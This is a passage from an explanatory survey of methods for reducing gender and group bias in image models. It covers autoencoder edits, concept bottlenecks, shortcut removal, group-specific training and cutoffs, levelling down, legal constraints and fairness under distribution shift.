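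The loss of accuracy on other tasks depends on the mix of original and decoded embeddings. At 60%, CLIP's accuracy on ten easy ImageNet categories fell from 99.5% to 97.5%. With only the decoded embedding, it fell to 59.1%, probably because the autoencoder had learned to rebuild only faces.

DebiasLens looked more useful on InternVL2, a model that answers questions about pictures. The share of questions on which the answers differed significantly between men and women fell by 40% to 50% with DebiasLens, and the model lost less general ability than it did with the other methods tested.

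### Subtracting one gender's units from the other's

Bărbălau, Păduraru and colleagues (2025) argue in *Rethinking Sparse Autoencoders* that suppressing units does so much damage because an autoencoder's units represent mixtures such as "human + male" and "human + female", rather than "male" or "female" alone. Deleting both units therefore also deletes information about hair and eyes.

Their alternative, Select-and-Project, works on CLIP's picture embeddings:

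1. Select the 16 units whose values differ most between men and women.
2. Train a linear classifier to predict gender from these units. It tends to give one gender's units positive weights and the other's negative weights.
3. Add up the directions that the autoencoder uses to detect these units, multiplied by the classifier's weights. Roughly, (human + female) − (human + male) = female − male.
4. Delete the resulting direction from every embedding.

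They trained an autoencoder with 16,384 units on about 37 million varied pictures and tested the method on CelebA. The imbalance score in the next table is 0 if the top 500 matches for a caption have the same gender mix as the whole collection. The last column shows how well CLIP still recognises hair colour in the gender and hair colour group where it does worst.

| Edit | Gender imbalance | Max Skew (not multiplied by 100) | Worst AUC for hair colour |
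|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.114 | 0.294 | 0.755 |
| Suppress the 16 units | 0.061 | 0.263 | 0.528 |
| Delete all 16 directions | 0.035 | 0.235 | 0.629 |
| Select-and-Project | 0.079 | 0.261 | 0.752 |

Select-and-Project preserved hair colour almost perfectly, but about 70% of the gender imbalance remained. The edits that removed more of the imbalance also removed much of the information about hair. On FairFace, a more varied collection of faces, the imbalance fell further, from 0.130 to 0.048, but there was no second task to measure how much other information was lost.

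The paper's headline result is a 3.2-fold improvement over the usual way of suppressing units. This overstates the gain, because the version of the usual method used for comparison had more than doubled CelebA's original imbalance, to 0.260. Some evidence still suggests that the autoencoder helps. A gender direction learned directly from the embeddings raised the imbalance to 0.146, so limiting the direction to 16 well-chosen units was an improvement. Combining Select-and-Project with BendVLM lowered the imbalance to 0.010, compared with 0.019 for BendVLM alone.

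Both papers mainly measure success by what the edited model retrieves or answers, so it remains unclear whether a new probe could still detect gender in the embeddings.

### Predicting through named concepts

A concept bottleneck model uses features that are named from the start. It scores a picture for each concept on a list, such as "a stove" or "a backpack", then predicts the label from a weighted sum of these scores. A developer can read the weights and remove any concept that looks biased.

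Tong, Salaun and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Mitigating Bias in Concept Bottleneck Models for Fair and Interpretable Image Classification*, using 20,792 imSitu pictures of people doing 200 activities. The language model GPT-3 wrote the list of concepts, and CLIP scored each picture against them. The researchers measured bias as the amount of information about gender that the model adds, using the amplification score from *Balanced Datasets Are Not Enough*.

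| Model | Accuracy | Amplification |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary classifier on CLIP embeddings | 44.1% | 8.7 |
| The same, with adversarial training | 42.8% | 7.2 |
| Concept bottleneck | 41.5% | 8.2 |
| The same, with adversarial training | 40.1% | 6.9 |
| Concept bottleneck using only each picture's strongest concepts | 43.4% | 7.8 |
| The same, with adversarial training | 42.7% | 6.3 |

Using named concepts barely reduced amplification. To find the concepts responsible, Tong and colleagues trained the model to predict gender and looked at the largest weights. Some of the concepts were obvious, such as "a necktie" and "a blouse", but others were not, including "clay" and "a mat" for men, and "a goal" and "a mixer" for women.

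Removing biased concepts and retraining the model did not make it fairer. In the finished model, without retraining, zeroing the 50 concepts that best predicted gender lowered amplification by 0.5 points, and zeroing 46 that a language model had rated as biased lowered it by 0.3 points. Each of these two edits lowered accuracy by about 0.6 points.

Tong and colleagues conclude that adversarial training gives a better trade-off than deleting concepts. The clearest evidence comes from the version that used only the strongest concepts, where amplification fell by about 1.5 points and accuracy fell by 0.7 points. In the plain concept bottleneck, amplification fell by 1.3 points and accuracy fell by 1.5 points, which is little better than deletion.

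They suggest that every concept reveals some information about gender, so the retrained model learned to use what remained. They inferred this from the failed retraining and did not measure it for each concept, but the way CLIP computes the scores makes it plausible. The score for "a stove" is a weighted sum of the 512 numbers in the picture's embedding, and those numbers carry information about the whole picture, including the person. With more than 512 concepts, the scores can preserve nearly everything in the embedding, and deleting 50 of them changes little.

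The model used 332 concepts to classify one picture of a person frying food. The strongest, including "a stove" and "a kitchen", made sense, but the 307 weakest together counted for about as much as the strongest eight. Without those 307, the model changed its answer from "frying" to "cooking". The names of a model's strongest concepts can therefore be an incomplete guide to how it reaches its prediction.

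### Fixing one shortcut can worsen another

Retraining did not make the concept model worse, but a repair can do harm. *A Whac-A-Mole Dilemma* (Li, Evtimov and colleagues, 2023) introduces a dataset called UrbanCars to study this. Each picture shows a car pasted onto a background, with another object beside it. The task is to tell "urban" cars, such as sedans, from "country" cars, such as trucks. The background and the object each match the type of car in 95% of the training pictures. For example, a sedan may appear in an alley or beside a fire hydrant, and a truck may appear beside a cow.

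An ordinary ResNet-50 was right 97.6% of the time on pictures with the same mix as the training data. Li and colleagues then tested how far accuracy dropped when one or both cues were misleading. They also tried several remedies that use labels for the cues. One of these is to balance the data by discarding pictures until every combination of car and labelled cue is equally common:

| Training | Drop with misleading background | Drop with misleading object | Drop with both misleading |
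|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 15.3 points | 11.2 points | 69.2 points |
| Balanced by background | none | 36.4 points | 35.8 points |
| Balanced by object | 60.2 points | none | 62.4 points |
| Balanced by both | 4.7 points | 0.3 points | 6.3 points |

Balancing by one cue solved the problem with that cue but made the problem with the other cue three to four times worse. All four methods that used labels showed the same pattern, though it was much milder in some. Balancing by both cues avoided this, but overall accuracy fell to 71.1%. Only about ten urban and ten country cars in the training set had both a misleading background and a misleading object, so balancing the eight combinations left about 80 of the 8,000 training pictures.

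Methods that infer the shortcut from a network's early mistakes had similar trouble. One of them, JTT, uses a briefly trained network to find difficult pictures. That network relied mostly on the background after one pass through the training data, but about equally on the background and the object after two. JTT's results therefore depended on how many passes the network had made. With one pass, the drop for backgrounds shrank to 8.1 points and the drop for objects grew to 13.3. With two passes, the drop for objects shrank to 5.3 points and the drop for backgrounds grew to 23.3.

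The researchers found the same effect in ImageNet. Many of its training pictures of cartons carry a watermark in Chinese characters, apparently from carton manufacturers. When the researchers added a similar watermark to every test picture, ResNet-50's overall accuracy fell from 76.1% to 49.4%, while its accuracy on cartons rose by 40 percentage points. Training on pictures with altered textures made a network rely less on texture but more on the watermark. Adding the watermark now raised its accuracy on cartons by 36 points, compared with 30 before.

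Their remedy, Last Layer Ensemble, trains several final layers on top of the same network, each on pictures with one cue altered. Another classifier estimates which kind of alteration a new picture resembles and weights the final layers accordingly. On UrbanCars, this reduced the drops to 2.1, 2.7 and 5.9 points. The method doesn't need labels for individual pictures, but the developer has to know which kinds of shortcut exist and how to alter them.

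### Two cues and one label

*Peel, Don't Whack* (Alavi, 2026) works out when fixing one shortcut hurts, for simple linear models whose cues are independent among pictures with the same label. If the two labels are equally common and a cue matches the label with probability q, the best model gives that cue a weight of ln(q / (1 − q)). To score a label, the model adds the weights of the cues that point to it and subtracts the weights of those that point away from it.

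Suppose a model tags photographs as "cooking" or "not cooking" using three cues:

- The real evidence, a pan in use, matches the label 80% of the time and gets a weight of ln 4 = 1.4.
- A kitchen matches the label 75% of the time and gets ln 3 = 1.1.
- Long hair matches it 90% of the time, because most of the cooks in the data are women, and gets ln 9 = 2.2.

These are the scores for people cooking with a visible pan. The model tags a person correctly if the score is above zero.

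| Person cooking | All cues | Kitchen cue removed | Hair cue removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long hair, in a kitchen | 4.7 | 3.6 | 2.5 |
| Long hair, outdoors | 2.5 | 3.6 | 0.3 |
| Short hair, in a kitchen | 0.3 | −0.8 | 2.5 |
| Short hair, outdoors | −1.9 | −0.8 | 0.3 |

At first, the model misclassifies only short-haired people cooking outdoors. If the developer removes the kitchen cue, the model also misclassifies short-haired people in kitchens, most of whom are men. The weight on hair has not changed, but the kitchen cue no longer helps to outweigh it. Removing the hair cue instead makes every row correct, even though the model still uses the kitchen cue.

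Alavi proved that these patterns hold in general. Removing a shortcut makes the model misclassify a group it had classified correctly if the shortcut pointed to the correct label and the group's score was above zero but no larger than the shortcut's weight. Removing more shortcuts never lowers the accuracy of the worst group, although it may lower the accuracy of other groups. The model classifies every group correctly once the real evidence outweighs all the remaining shortcuts combined. A developer therefore doesn't have to remove every shortcut, and should start with the strongest.

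Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025) reached a similar conclusion from experiments in *MiMu*, where networks relied more on backgrounds than on watermarks. They warn that a developer who doesn't know which shortcut is stronger may remove the weaker one and leave the model relying more on the stronger one.

Tests on real networks mostly fit the theory. Alavi pasted birds onto land or water backgrounds and added a watermark as a second shortcut. Alavi then "covered" a shortcut by training on edited pictures in which it was random. Covering only the background raised the worst group's accuracy from 66.5% to 93.4%, but accuracy on pictures where only the watermark was misleading fell from 97.3% to 93.5%. Covering both raised the worst group's accuracy to 98.2%. In another experiment, covering four of eight artificial shortcuts lowered accuracy by 42 points on pictures where only the other four were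 misleading.

Testing the eight shortcuts one at a time could also miss them. Changing a single cue rarely changed the prediction, because the other seven outweighed it. A test that counted changed predictions found no shortcuts in three of five runs, whereas one that measured how far the score moved found all eight. So if a developer swaps one feature and gets the same answer, the model may still be using that feature.

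Covering a shortcut requires edits that leave the real evidence intact, and automatic editors make mistakes. If the real evidence matches the label with probability p, the largest share of damaged edits that still leaves every group correct is

(p − q) / (2p − 1),

where q measures how well the remaining shortcuts together predict the label. In the cooking example, covering hair alone leaves the kitchen, so q is 0.75 and the limit is (0.80 − 0.75) / 0.60, or about 8%. Covering both leaves nothing to predict from, so q is 0.5 and the limit is 50%. In the bird experiment with only the background covered, 5% of damaged edits lowered the worst group's accuracy from 93.4% to 63.4%.

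Good edits are easy to make for pasted backgrounds and much harder to make for people. Alavi's full procedure, PEEL, gets candidate shortcuts either from a list or from a network's own mistakes. With exact edits, it raised the worst group's accuracy on UrbanCars from 20.0% to about 94%. On CelebA, where the task was to recognise blond hair and the shortcut was gender, it had to rely on an image generator for the edits. PEEL identified gender as a shortcut, but the worst group's accuracy was 42.8%, slightly below the 44.8% of ordinary training. In one run, a quality check rejected the direct gender edit and left one for "beard". In the other two runs, no edit passed. Alavi concludes that the main obstacle is editing the images rather than finding the shortcut.

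### What removing "all" biased features would require

A developer who wants to remove all biased features first needs a complete list of them. *Causally motivated multi-shortcut identification and removal* points out that earlier work assumed shortcuts were either known in advance or discoverable with tools such as heat maps. That assumption is fragile. ImageNet is one of the most studied image datasets in the field, yet Li and colleagues found a new shortcut in it, the carton watermark, that affected nearly every model they tested.

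Better search tools will find more shortcuts, but the training data alone is not always enough to determine which cues are shortcuts, and when it isn't, someone has to supply that knowledge. Alavi cites a result that two different processes can produce exactly the same training pictures but differ in which cue will keep working elsewhere.

Most methods also handle one protected attribute at a time, although the features overlap. An and colleagues found that 40% of the units they labelled "age" were also skewed by gender. In their control experiment, suppressing the age units lowered the gender skew more than suppressing the gender units did. But when they used only the decoded embeddings, suppressing the age units raised the race skew to 63.0, compared with 57.6 for random units. Suppressing the units for all three attributes together worked better, lowering the skew by 11.4% for gender,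 19.5% for age and 12.0% for race, though most of the skew remained for each.

These figures measure each attribute separately, which can hide unfairness towards combinations such as Black women. Suppose a search for "doctor" in a collection with equal numbers of Black women, Black men, White women and White men returns 100 photographs:

| | Women | Men | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black | 5 | 45 | 50 |
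| White | 45 | 5 | 50 |
| Total | 50 | 50 | 100 |

The skew is zero for both gender and race, yet Black women make up 5% of the results instead of 25%. Embeddings can follow the same pattern. If one number in an embedding averages −1 for Black women and White men and +1 for Black men and White women, then men and women have the same average, and so do Black and White people. LEACE, applied to gender and race as separate attributes, would leave this number unchanged, and a linear classifier could still use it to disadvantage Black women.

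A developer can avoid this by treating every combination as a separate group, but the groups become small. FairFace records two genders, seven racial groups and nine age ranges, which makes 126 combinations. An and colleagues drew on nearly 11,000 FairFace pictures for their tests, an average of about 87 per combination, with fewer for the rarer ones. Select-and-Project cannot currently handle such groups, because the step that protects hair colour works only for attributes with two values.

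## Corrections that leave the attribute information in the model

A developer who can't remove gender information from a network can still change how that information affects the output. The corrections in this section leave the encoded information in place and change a later step, such as the final layer, the decision cutoff or the list of labels that users see. Most follow the strategy of awareness, so they require knowing who belongs to which group.

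### A bias of known size

*Towards Fairness in Visual Recognition*, by Wang and colleagues, compares this strategy with blindness. To know the exact size of the bias, the researchers created it themselves by skewing CIFAR-10, a collection of tiny photographs with 5,000 training pictures for each of ten kinds of object. In the skewed version, CIFAR-10S, 95% of the training pictures are in colour for five kinds and 95% are greyscale for the other five. Colour stands in for the protected attribute. The test set contains every picture in both colour and greyscale, so a network that has learned to associate colour with certain objects loses accuracy.

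An ordinary ResNet-18, a smaller relative of ResNet-50, trained on the skewed data classified 89.0% of the colour test pictures correctly. A network trained only on greyscale pictures classified 93.0% of the same colour pictures correctly, even though the skewed data contained strictly more information.

These are the results for the main remedies. The bias score measures how unevenly a model assigns each label to colour and greyscale pictures, from 0 (evenly) to 0.5 (entirely to one kind).

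| Method | What it does | Accuracy | Bias score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | Nothing about colour | 88.5% | 0.074 |
| Oversampling | Shows rare combinations more often | 89.1% | 0.066 |
| Adversarial training (two versions) | Tries to hide colour | 83.8% and 84.1% | 0.101 and 0.094 |
| Reducing Bias Amplification | Adjusts all the finished predictions together | 88.6% | 0.054 |
| Domain-discriminative training | Predicts object and colour jointly, then corrects for frequency | 90.3% | 0.040 |
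| Domain-independent training | Trains one final layer per group and adds the scores | 92.0% | 0.004 |

Domain-discriminative training gives the network 20 possible answers instead of ten, such as "colour truck" and "greyscale truck". It then divides each answer's probability by how common that answer was in training. Suppose most trucks are in colour and most cats are in greyscale, with colour trucks making up 9.5% of the training pictures and colour cats 0.5%. For an unclear colour picture, the network gives "colour truck" 60% and "colour cat" 10%. Dividing gives 0.60 / 0.095 = 6.3 for the truck and 0.10 / 0.005 = 20 for the cat, so the answer changes to "cat". This correction assumes that objects and colour are unrelated in the pictures the network is used on, as they were by design in the test set.

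Reducing Bias Amplification needs the whole batch of test images before it can finalize any prediction, so it can't be used in a service that answers one user at a time.

### Adding up the groups' scores

Domain-independent training, which did best, works like this:

1. All pictures pass through the same network, which computes one shared representation.
2. The network has a separate final layer for each group, here one for colour and one for greyscale. Each training picture adjusts only its own group's final layer, along with the shared network.
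3. For a new picture, both final layers score every object. The program adds the two scores for each object and picks the highest total.

The colour layer is trained only on colour pictures, so colour cannot help it tell a truck from a cat. But its training data contains 4,750 trucks and only 250 cats. For a picture too blurred to identify, it should favour "truck" by 19 to 1, which raises the truck's score above the cat's by ln 19, or about 2.9. The greyscale layer is trained on the reverse proportions and favours "cat" by the same amount. When the program adds the two layers' scores, these differences cancel, leaving the evidence about shape. Real layers will not cancel so neatly, but the experiment fits this explanation. Using only the layer that matched the picture gave 88.9% accuracy, hardly better than ordinary training.

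The model needs group labels only during training, so it doesn't require a label for whether a new picture is in colour. Training doesn't force the shared network to discard information about colour.

Adversarial training made the network less accurate than no correction, and the network still encoded colour. A linear probe could tell colour from greyscale in its representation 99.0% of the time before the training and 78.2% afterwards. Wang and colleagues attribute the loss of accuracy to blurred boundaries between objects. Their earlier probe showed that a network picks up the difference between colour and greyscale just by learning to recognise objects, so forcing it to treat the two alike damages features it needs.

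Since colour is much simpler than gender, they repeated the test with other pairs. In one, the second "group" consisted of similar pictures from ImageNet. Ordinary training reached 79.4%, the adversarial methods 74.1% and 73.1%, and domain-independent training 83.5%. Oversampling fell slightly below ordinary training, at 78.6%, because it repeated the few ImageNet pictures so often that the network memorised them.

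### From grey trucks to faces

The methods ranked differently on CelebA, the paper's only real data about people. Wang and colleagues trained networks to recognise attributes such as smiling, and weighted the test so that men and women who had an attribute counted equally. Oversampling, the simplest remedy, scored highest, with 77.6 out of 100 on a ranking measure, followed by domain-independent training at 76.3, ordinary training at 74.7 and adversarial training at 71.9. Wang and colleagues still recommend domain-independent training. They explain that oversampling does well when the groups look fairly similar, the skew is moderate and the dataset is large enough to make memorising difficult.

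Whether separate final layers help also depends on skew. Domain-independent training improved results on every attribute for which more than 80% of the positive examples came from one gender. With less skew, the harm from training each final layer on fewer pictures could outweigh the benefit. *Fair Attribute Classification through Latent Space De-biasing* (2020) reports results consistent with this. Its method, which adds generated faces to the training data, beat domain-independent training on attributes with low to moderate skew.

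*A Large-Scale Empirical Study on Improving the Fairness of Image Classification Models* (Yang, Jiang and colleagues, 2024) compared 13 methods and ran each experiment ten times. Adversarial training was the least fair of the methods that change how a network trains. Domain-independent training did very well or very badly depending on the protected attribute. When it was used to predict gender in UTKFace, a dataset of faces, the gap between racial groups was about 2 percentage points, while the gap between age groups was 81 points. Each figure is the larger of two gaps, one in the true positive rate and one in the false positive rate.

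The same study also tested three methods that leave a trained network unchanged and alter its input images, for example by adding a specially computed patch or border. These did worse overall. On CelebA, the larger gap stayed above 52 points for all three, compared with about 5 points for undersampling, which discards images until the groups are balanced.

Separate final layers also need enough data. In *Fair Visual Recognition in Limited Data Regime using Self-Supervision and Self-Distillation*, Mazumder, Singh and Namboodiri (2021) kept only 5% of CIFAR-10S, which left about a dozen pictures of each rare combination. Domain-independent training's bias score rose 575%, from 0.004 to about 0.027, but stayed far below ordinary training's score, which rose to 0.349. On colour pictures, domain-independent training was right 59.3% of the time and ordinary training 41.0%, compared with 65.6% for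 a network trained on greyscale versions of the same pictures.

Mazumder and colleagues closed the remaining gap with two general-purpose techniques. One trains the network to represent two altered versions of the same picture similarly, and the other trains a second copy of the network to match the first copy's probabilities. Combined with domain-independent training, these techniques raised accuracy to 66.4%. Neither uses group labels, so part of the problem seems to have been poor learning from little data.

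### Training for the worst-off group

GroupDRO (group distributionally robust optimization) changes what training tries to achieve. Ordinary training lowers the average loss over all pictures, so a small group counts for little. GroupDRO instead looks for the weights θ that minimise

max over groups g of (average loss of θ on group g).

The program keeps an importance weight for each group and raises it when that group's loss is high. Developers often define a group as a combination of label and attribute, such as blond men. Suppose two groups start with a weight of 0.5 each and have losses of 0.2 and 0.6. The program multiplies each weight by e raised to the group's loss, then rescales the weights to add up to 1, which gives 0.40 and 0.60. The next update to the network therefore gives more weight to the second group's loss. Developers usually scale the losses down first so that the weights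 change slowly.

Last-layer retraining takes less computation. The developer trains a network as usual, freezes everything except the final layer, and retrains that layer on a small set of pictures in which every combination of label and group is equally common. The cooking example from the previous section shows why this can work. Long hair matched the label "cooking" 90% of the time and got a weight of ln 9 = 2.2. In a balanced set it matches half the time, so its best weight is ln 1 = 0, while the pan in use keeps its weight of 1.4. The representation still encodes hair, but the new final layer doesn't use it.

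Retraining the final layer can only reweight features that the frozen network already computes. If the network recognises a lesion less well on dark skin because its training data included few such pictures, a new final layer cannot add the missing features.

Both methods do well on standard tests for shortcuts. *Are Bias Mitigation Techniques for Deep Learning Effective?* (2021) found that GroupDRO improved average accuracy across four CelebA groups, defined by hair colour and gender, by 7% to 8% over standard training. But on two datasets with several sources of bias, GroupDRO and every other method that relied on labels for the bias did worse than standard training.

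These methods look weaker in the comparison by Tan and colleagues, because it tests them against ordinary networks with well-chosen settings. The table gives the score of the worse-off group. The score is AUC multiplied by 100 for the two skin-image datasets, HAM10000 and Fitz17k, and accuracy for the others. "Decoupled" refers to methods that use separate classifiers for each group, including domain-independent training.

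| Dataset | Ordinary | Decoupled | GroupDRO | Last-layer retraining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CelebA | 83.8 | 83.5 | 83.5 | 83.8 |
| UTKFace | 91.8 | 90.8 | 91.4 | 91.6 |
| FairFace | 66.3 | 66.6 | 65.2 | 62.5 |
| Facet | 64.3 | 62.6 | 64.1 | 63.1 |
| HAM10000 | 84.7 | 84.0 | 84.0 | 82.5 |
| Fitz17k | 88.4 | 88.5 | 90.1 | 88.6 |
| Waterbirds | 84.2 | 64.5 | 84.5 | 89.1 |

Last-layer retraining improved results by nearly 5 points on Waterbirds but only negligibly on the datasets of people. On those datasets, only GroupDRO on Fitz17k clearly helped a worse-off group. Decoupled classifiers did badly on Waterbirds, where their accuracy differed by 20 points between land and water backgrounds.

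The ordinary networks in this table were selected using group labels, which partly explains how well they did. Tan and colleagues trained many of these networks, noted the best score any of them reached for each group, and picked the network closest to that ideal pair of scores. For example, if one network scores 90 for men and 80 for women and another scores 88 and 85, the ideal is 90 and 85. They would choose the second network because it is 2 points from the ideal, while the first is 5 points away. A developer can do this with any set of trained networks if the pictures used to compare them have group labels. The settings most worth varying were the optimizer (the rule for adjusting weights), its learning rate and the pretrained weights, while the depth of the network mattered less.

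Such reversals are to be expected in this literature. Sarridis, Koutlis and colleagues (2025) point out in *VB-Mitigator* that studies use different datasets and measures, which makes methods hard to compare fairly. They built a shared software framework to address this.

### Different cutoffs for different groups

The simplest correction changes only the cutoff above which a score counts as a "yes" and leaves the whole network, including its final layer, unchanged. Hardt, Price and Srebro's 2016 method sets a separate cutoff for each group.

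Here is an invented example. A model screens 1,000 people in each of two groups, and 100 people in each group are sick. With a cutoff of 0.50 for everyone, it finds 90 of the sick people in group A but only 70 in group B. A hospital that wants to find the same share in both groups could lower the cutoff for B or raise it for A:

| | Sick people found in A | Sick people found in B | False alarms in A | False alarms in B | Sick people missed in total |
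|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same cutoff, 0.50 | 90 | 70 | 90 | 90 | 40 |
| Lower B's cutoff to 0.35 | 90 | 90 | 90 | 225 | 20 |
| Raise A's cutoff to 0.70 | 70 | 70 | 27 | 90 | 60 |

Lowering B's cutoff finds 20 more sick people and causes 135 more false alarms, all in group B. That is probably worthwhile if a false alarm leads to a second X-ray, but it may not be if it leads to surgery. Raising A's cutoff makes the groups just as equal, but the model misses 20 more sick people and nobody in group B benefits. Both options get a perfect score on a measure that includes only the gap between the groups.

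Neither option satisfies separation, which also requires equal rates of false alarms. With the original cutoffs, 10% of healthy people in each group get a false alarm, but the model finds 90% of the sick in A and 70% in B. Changing B's cutoff to find more of the sick also causes more false alarms. If the hospital wants to keep false alarms at 10%, the model can find at most 70% of the sick in B, so the share it finds in A has to fall to 70% as well.

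No single cutoff for A gives exactly that result, so the hospital would have to use chance. It could follow the model for a randomly chosen 75% of group A, and for the other 25% ignore the X-ray and flag one person in ten at random. The share of sick people found is then

0.75 × 90% + 0.25 × 10% = 70%,

and false alarms stay at 10%. Some sick people in group A would go untreated because of a lottery. *Does the End Justify the Means?* (2022) examines the ethics of this algorithm and treats randomized cutoffs as a separate moral problem from group-specific ones.

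High scores for both equalized odds and demographic parity can also be a warning sign. Tan and colleagues tested OxonFair, a toolkit that tunes cutoffs for each group, on the skin lesions in HAM10000. It raised the equalized odds score from 86.8 to 99.3 out of 100 and the demographic parity score from 81.5 to 99.3. Malignant lesions are more common in older people, and when disease rates differ between groups, a model can meet both criteria only by flagging sick and healthy people about equally often. Since 86% of the lesions are benign, the tuned model may have flagged almost nobody. Its AUC stayed at 88.5, but AUC doesn't depend on the cutoffs, so it would be the same even if the model had flagged almost nobody.

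### Levelling down

Levelling down is philosophers' term for achieving equality by making the better-off worse off and nobody better off. Raising A's cutoff is an example. Zietlow, Lohaus and colleagues (2022), in *Leveling Down in Computer Vision*, found a more extreme case when they tested a range of existing fairness methods on 13 attributes in CelebA, including oversampling, adversarial training and domain-independent training. These methods lowered accuracy for both men and women, and the gaps narrowed because the better-served group lost more.

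This seems to contradict the earlier comparison, where domain-independent training and oversampling improved results on CelebA, because the two studies weighted cases differently. Wang and colleagues gave extra weight to rare cases, such as men with an attribute found mostly in women, while Zietlow and colleagues weighted cases by how often they occurred. A method can do better on the rare cases and still make more mistakes overall.

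Zietlow and colleagues trace the problem to the size of vision networks. They split each group's error into noise in the labels, bias (the error that remains because the model cannot fit the data) and variance (the extra error on new data). The gap between groups A and B is then

|N_A + B_A + V_A − (N_B + B_B + V_B)|.

In a small model, noise and bias account for most of the gap in error between groups. Both show up in the training data, so a developer can balance them there. A large vision network can fit its training pictures with hardly any errors for either group. The gap then reduces to the difference in variance, |V_A − V_B|, which appears only on new pictures, so a penalty for unequal training errors has almost nothing to correct. The penalty can still narrow the gap on new pictures by making the network worse. For example, a classifier that predicts "yes" for everyone has equal error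 rates for both groups. This may also be why GroupDRO often disappoints. Once the losses of all groups are close to zero, there is no worst group left to favour.

They recommend judging a model by its accuracy on the group it serves worst and collecting more data for that group, or generating pictures when that is impossible. Their program uses held-out data to find the group with the lowest accuracy, takes a face from that group and a few similar faces with the same label, and blends them into a new face with an image generator. With all 160,000 training pictures and four groups (men and women with and without the attribute), this raised the worst group's accuracy from 61.7% to 68.1%, while overall accuracy fell from 87.4% to 85.8%.

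With only two groups and 10,000 pictures, the worse-served group's accuracy rose by a quarter of a point, but the gap in correct positive predictions widened from 23.2 to 25.0 points. A developer who looked only at that gap would have rejected an improvement. Ordinary random distortions of the training pictures helped the worse-served group more than the generated faces did, raising its accuracy from 89.2% to 90.2%. Adding the generated faces brought it to 90.3%.

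Tan and colleagues turn the objection into a rule, which they call fairness without harm. A correction must not raise any group's error above its level under ordinary training. In the screening example, lowering B's cutoff might break this rule, because it adds 135 false alarms and finds only 20 more sick people. Counting all errors equally is therefore a poor guide when one kind is much worse than the other. A hospital could instead set a minimum, for instance that the model must find at least 85 of every 100 sick people in each group. With the original cutoffs, group B falls below this minimum. Lowering B's cutoff fixes this, while raising A's leaves both groups below the minimum.

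Some defenders of equality reply that a sensible principle of equality never favoured levelling down, because it ranks a state in which everyone is better off above one in which everyone is worse off. Equality then matters for choosing among options that don't leave everyone worse off than they could be. Others reply that unequal error rates can wrong people even if nobody would gain from equalising them, for instance when the developer collected data carelessly for one group. This explains why group B has a complaint, but it hardly shows that missing more sick people in group A would resolve it.

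The objection is also weaker when the model distributes something scarce. If a company has ten jobs, a stricter cutoff for one group leaves more jobs for the other, so somebody benefits. Screening for illness is different because finding one patient does not usually prevent the hospital from finding another.

### Withholding the answer

Some companies have dealt with a harmful label by no longer showing it. In 2015, Google Photos, an app that sorts people's pictures by content, labelled a photograph of two Black people "gorillas". Google apologised and blocked the label. When The New York Times tested the app in 2023 with pictures of many animals, it still did not find gorillas.

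In 2020, Google told developers that its image-tagging service would label people "person" instead of "man" or "woman", saying that gender cannot be inferred from appearance. In 2022, Microsoft withdrew the tools in its face service that estimated emotion, gender, age and several other attributes, immediately for new customers and by the end of June 2023 for existing ones. It kept some of these tools for an app that describes the world to blind people.

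Blocking a label reliably prevents one kind of insult and needs no group labels, but it doesn't change the network's representation. A network that mislabeled Black people as gorillas may still give pictures of both similar embeddings, which could affect search results or any classifier trained on those embeddings. Removing "woman" from a list of tags likewise leaves tags such as "dress" and "lipstick", which a probe could use to predict much the same thing.

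Withholding a label also makes it harder for outsiders to check whether the underlying problem persists, because they can't count how often the model assigns the hidden label to the wrong people. It also inconveniences users with a legitimate reason to search for the label, such as someone looking for their photographs from a zoo. The case for withholding gender labels is stronger, because those labels were annotators' guesses and few users of an image-tagging service need them.

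### Who has to supply group labels

Apart from blocking outputs, every correction in this section uses group labels somewhere, and the point at which it uses them matters in law.

| Correction | Group labels for training or tuning | Group of each new person |
|---|---|---|
| Domain-independent training | All training pictures | Not needed |
| GroupDRO | All training pictures | Not needed |
| Last-layer retraining | A small balanced set | Not needed |
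| Group-specific cutoffs | A set for choosing the cutoffs | Needed, or guessed by the model |
| Blocking a label | None | Not needed |

European data protection law restricts the use of especially sensitive data, which include race, health and sexual orientation but not gender or age. The EU's AI Act, as adopted in 2024, makes an exception for providers of high-risk systems, who may process such data if this is strictly necessary to detect and correct bias and if other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not suffice. They must limit access to the data, not pass them on, and delete them once they have corrected the bias. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed extending the exception to other AI systems and to organisations that merely use them. The EU amended the Act in 2026, so a developer who wants to rely on the exception has to use the amended text.

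In the United States the argument is mostly about how the groups are treated. The Civil Rights Act of 1991 forbids employers to adjust scores on employment tests, or to use different cutoffs, because of race, colour, religion, sex or national origin. An employer that sets separate cutoffs for men and women on such a test breaks the law even if the purpose is to equalise error rates. Using a network that learns to detect gender and apply different cutoffs internally, as the networks trained by Lohaus and colleagues did, also carries a legal risk.

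The law is less clear on methods that use group labels only during training and then apply one rule to everybody. In *Ricci v. DeStefano* (2009), the Supreme Court ruled against the city of New Haven, which had thrown out the results of a firefighter promotion exam because of racial differences in the scores. On a broad reading, the case forbids changing any selection procedure because of its racial results, which could include retraining a final layer on balanced data. On a narrower reading, it protects people who have already taken a test and were counting on the result, and leaves employers free to design a fairer test beforehand. A company that chooses among several networks before using any of them would face less legal risk under the narrower reading.

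## Whether a corrected model stays fair on new data

A hospital that buys a corrected model often has only the developer's test results. Developers usually test on images held out from the same collection they used for training, so a good result shows that the correction worked for those patients, scanners and labelling habits. The hospital's data will differ from the training data, a difference researchers call distribution shift. If the shift affects one group more than another, a gap between groups that the developer closed can reopen.

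Radiology models often do worse at new sites, even without a fairness correction. *Assessing the generalizability of artificial intelligence in radiology*, a 2025 review, found that they lost up to 24% of their specificity (the share of healthy people correctly cleared) outside the hospitals that supplied their training data. Sensitivity, the share of ill people found, stayed above 85% in most of these tests. These overall figures don't show which patients the extra errors affect.

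### 3,456 models trained in one city

Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2023) studied this question in *The Limits of Fair Medical Imaging AI In The Wild*. They trained models on MIMIC-CXR, a collection of 357,167 chest X-rays from Boston, and tested them on five other collections, two from Bethesda and one each from Stanford, Alicante and Hanoi. The collections differ greatly. For example, a collapsed lung appears in 3.4% of the X-rays from Boston, 28.4% of those in one Bethesda collection and 0.3% of those from Alicante.

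The number of models comes from trying every combination of

4 diagnoses × 4 attributes × 6 training methods × 12 settings × 3 random starts = 3,456.

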